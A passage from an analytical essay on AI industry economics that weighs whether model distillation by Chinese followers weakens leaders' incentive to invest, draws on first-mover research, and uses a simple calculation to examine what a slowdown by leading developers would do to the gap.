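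None of this refutes Arrow, who argued that companies would spend less than is best for society, not that their spending would fall. Leaders might spend even more if nobody could copy them. They may also be investing for reasons other than today's sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who expect self-improving AI may pay for discoveries that would not cover their costs in the six months before followers catch up. The accounts show that copying has not yet stopped leaders from investing. Revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, however, and copying could matter more if growth continued to weaken.

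Copying may discourage discovery more among followers than among leaders. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese developers distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast", because they faced fierce competition and were short of chips and good data. It is sensible for a company with little compute to let others test risky ideas first, but if every company in a country does this, none of them will test the ideas that could take them past the leaders.

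### Pioneers and later entrants

Research on other industries gives mixed support to the idea that the first company keeps its gains. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explained that a pioneer can learn ahead of its rivals, secure scarce resources and win customers who find it hard to switch. Later entrants can use what the pioneer paid to discover, wait until they know what customers want, and take up new technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt. Both sets of advantages exist in AI. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, which could leave less capacity for others. But customers of a service like Vercel can switch models easily.

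*Pioneer Advantage* (1993), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, measured how the first companies to sell in a market fared. Earlier surveys had put pioneers' average market share at about 30%, but they covered only companies that had survived, and some successful latecomers described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used reports written at the time to identify the first sellers in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. The companies that led these markets early in their growth had entered, on average, 13 years after the pioneers.

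Their study is a reason not to assume that AI's first discoverers will dominate it. Anthropic released its first reasoning model five months after OpenAI's o1 and has since become one of the leaders. But most of the 50 categories were consumer goods, and a follower that arrives after 13 years has a very different effect from one that arrives after five months. Market share also does not show whether a pioneer recovered its costs, since a company with a small share of a huge market may have earned enough to make the discovery worthwhile.

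### What happens if the leaders slow down?

Followers' dependence on leaders also matters for proposals to slow AI development while safeguards improve. Anthropic and OpenAI's Sam Altman have supported such proposals, but Anthropic will not slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz, and the prospectus warns that the company's safety measures could cause it to lose ground to competitors without similar constraints. The Trump administration has been reluctant to slow AI because it fears giving China the advantage. Hindustan Times responds that Chinese developers might not overtake American ones even if the Americans slowed down, comparing them to a water-skier behind a boat. AI Under Heaven likewise says a slowdown could be safe as long as Chinese developers feel pressure to copy American ones.

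A simple calculation shows what each side assumes. Let the leader gain 15 points a year, with a follower six months and therefore 7.5 points behind. The leader then slows to 5 points a year. For the first six months, even a fully dependent follower keeps its old pace, because it is still copying what the leader did before slowing down. The gap shrinks to 2.5 points. What follows depends on how fast the follower can advance without the leader:

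| Follower's pace without the leader | After the first six months |
|---|---|
| Cannot advance alone | Stays six months and 2.5 points behind |
| 8 points a year | Draws level after another ten months |
| 15 points a year | Draws level after another three months |

Even the dependent follower gets closer in ability, and if the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up after six months. The first six months would look the same in all three cases, so a government that watched only the gap would learn little about whether the followers were dependent. A slowdown keeps the leader ahead only if the leader still advances at least as fast as the followers could on their own.

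Nobody has measured that independent pace. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents of new American models and features tend to arrive four to six months later. The Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, defended distillation in August as a legitimate technique. Both suggest that much of the industry would slow down too. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example reasoning traces and has published methods that others use, and ByteDance is trying to become independent. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since autumn 2025, but scaling01 suggests several explanations, including distillation, training for the tests, and catching up being easier than leading. Most of these would help a follower less once it had caught up.

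Blocking distillation could make a later slowdown riskier. It lengthens followers' lag at first, but it also pushes them to build their own data suppliers and research methods, which could raise the pace they can sustain alone. For this reason, Hindustan Times suggests that American developers may come to regret cutting off their rivals. The case for blocking distillation rests on a more immediate danger. AI Under Heaven takes a relaxed view of a slowdown, but it warns that copied models give the Chinese government better tools for cyberattacks, and that copying a model able to improve itself could end China's dependence altogether.
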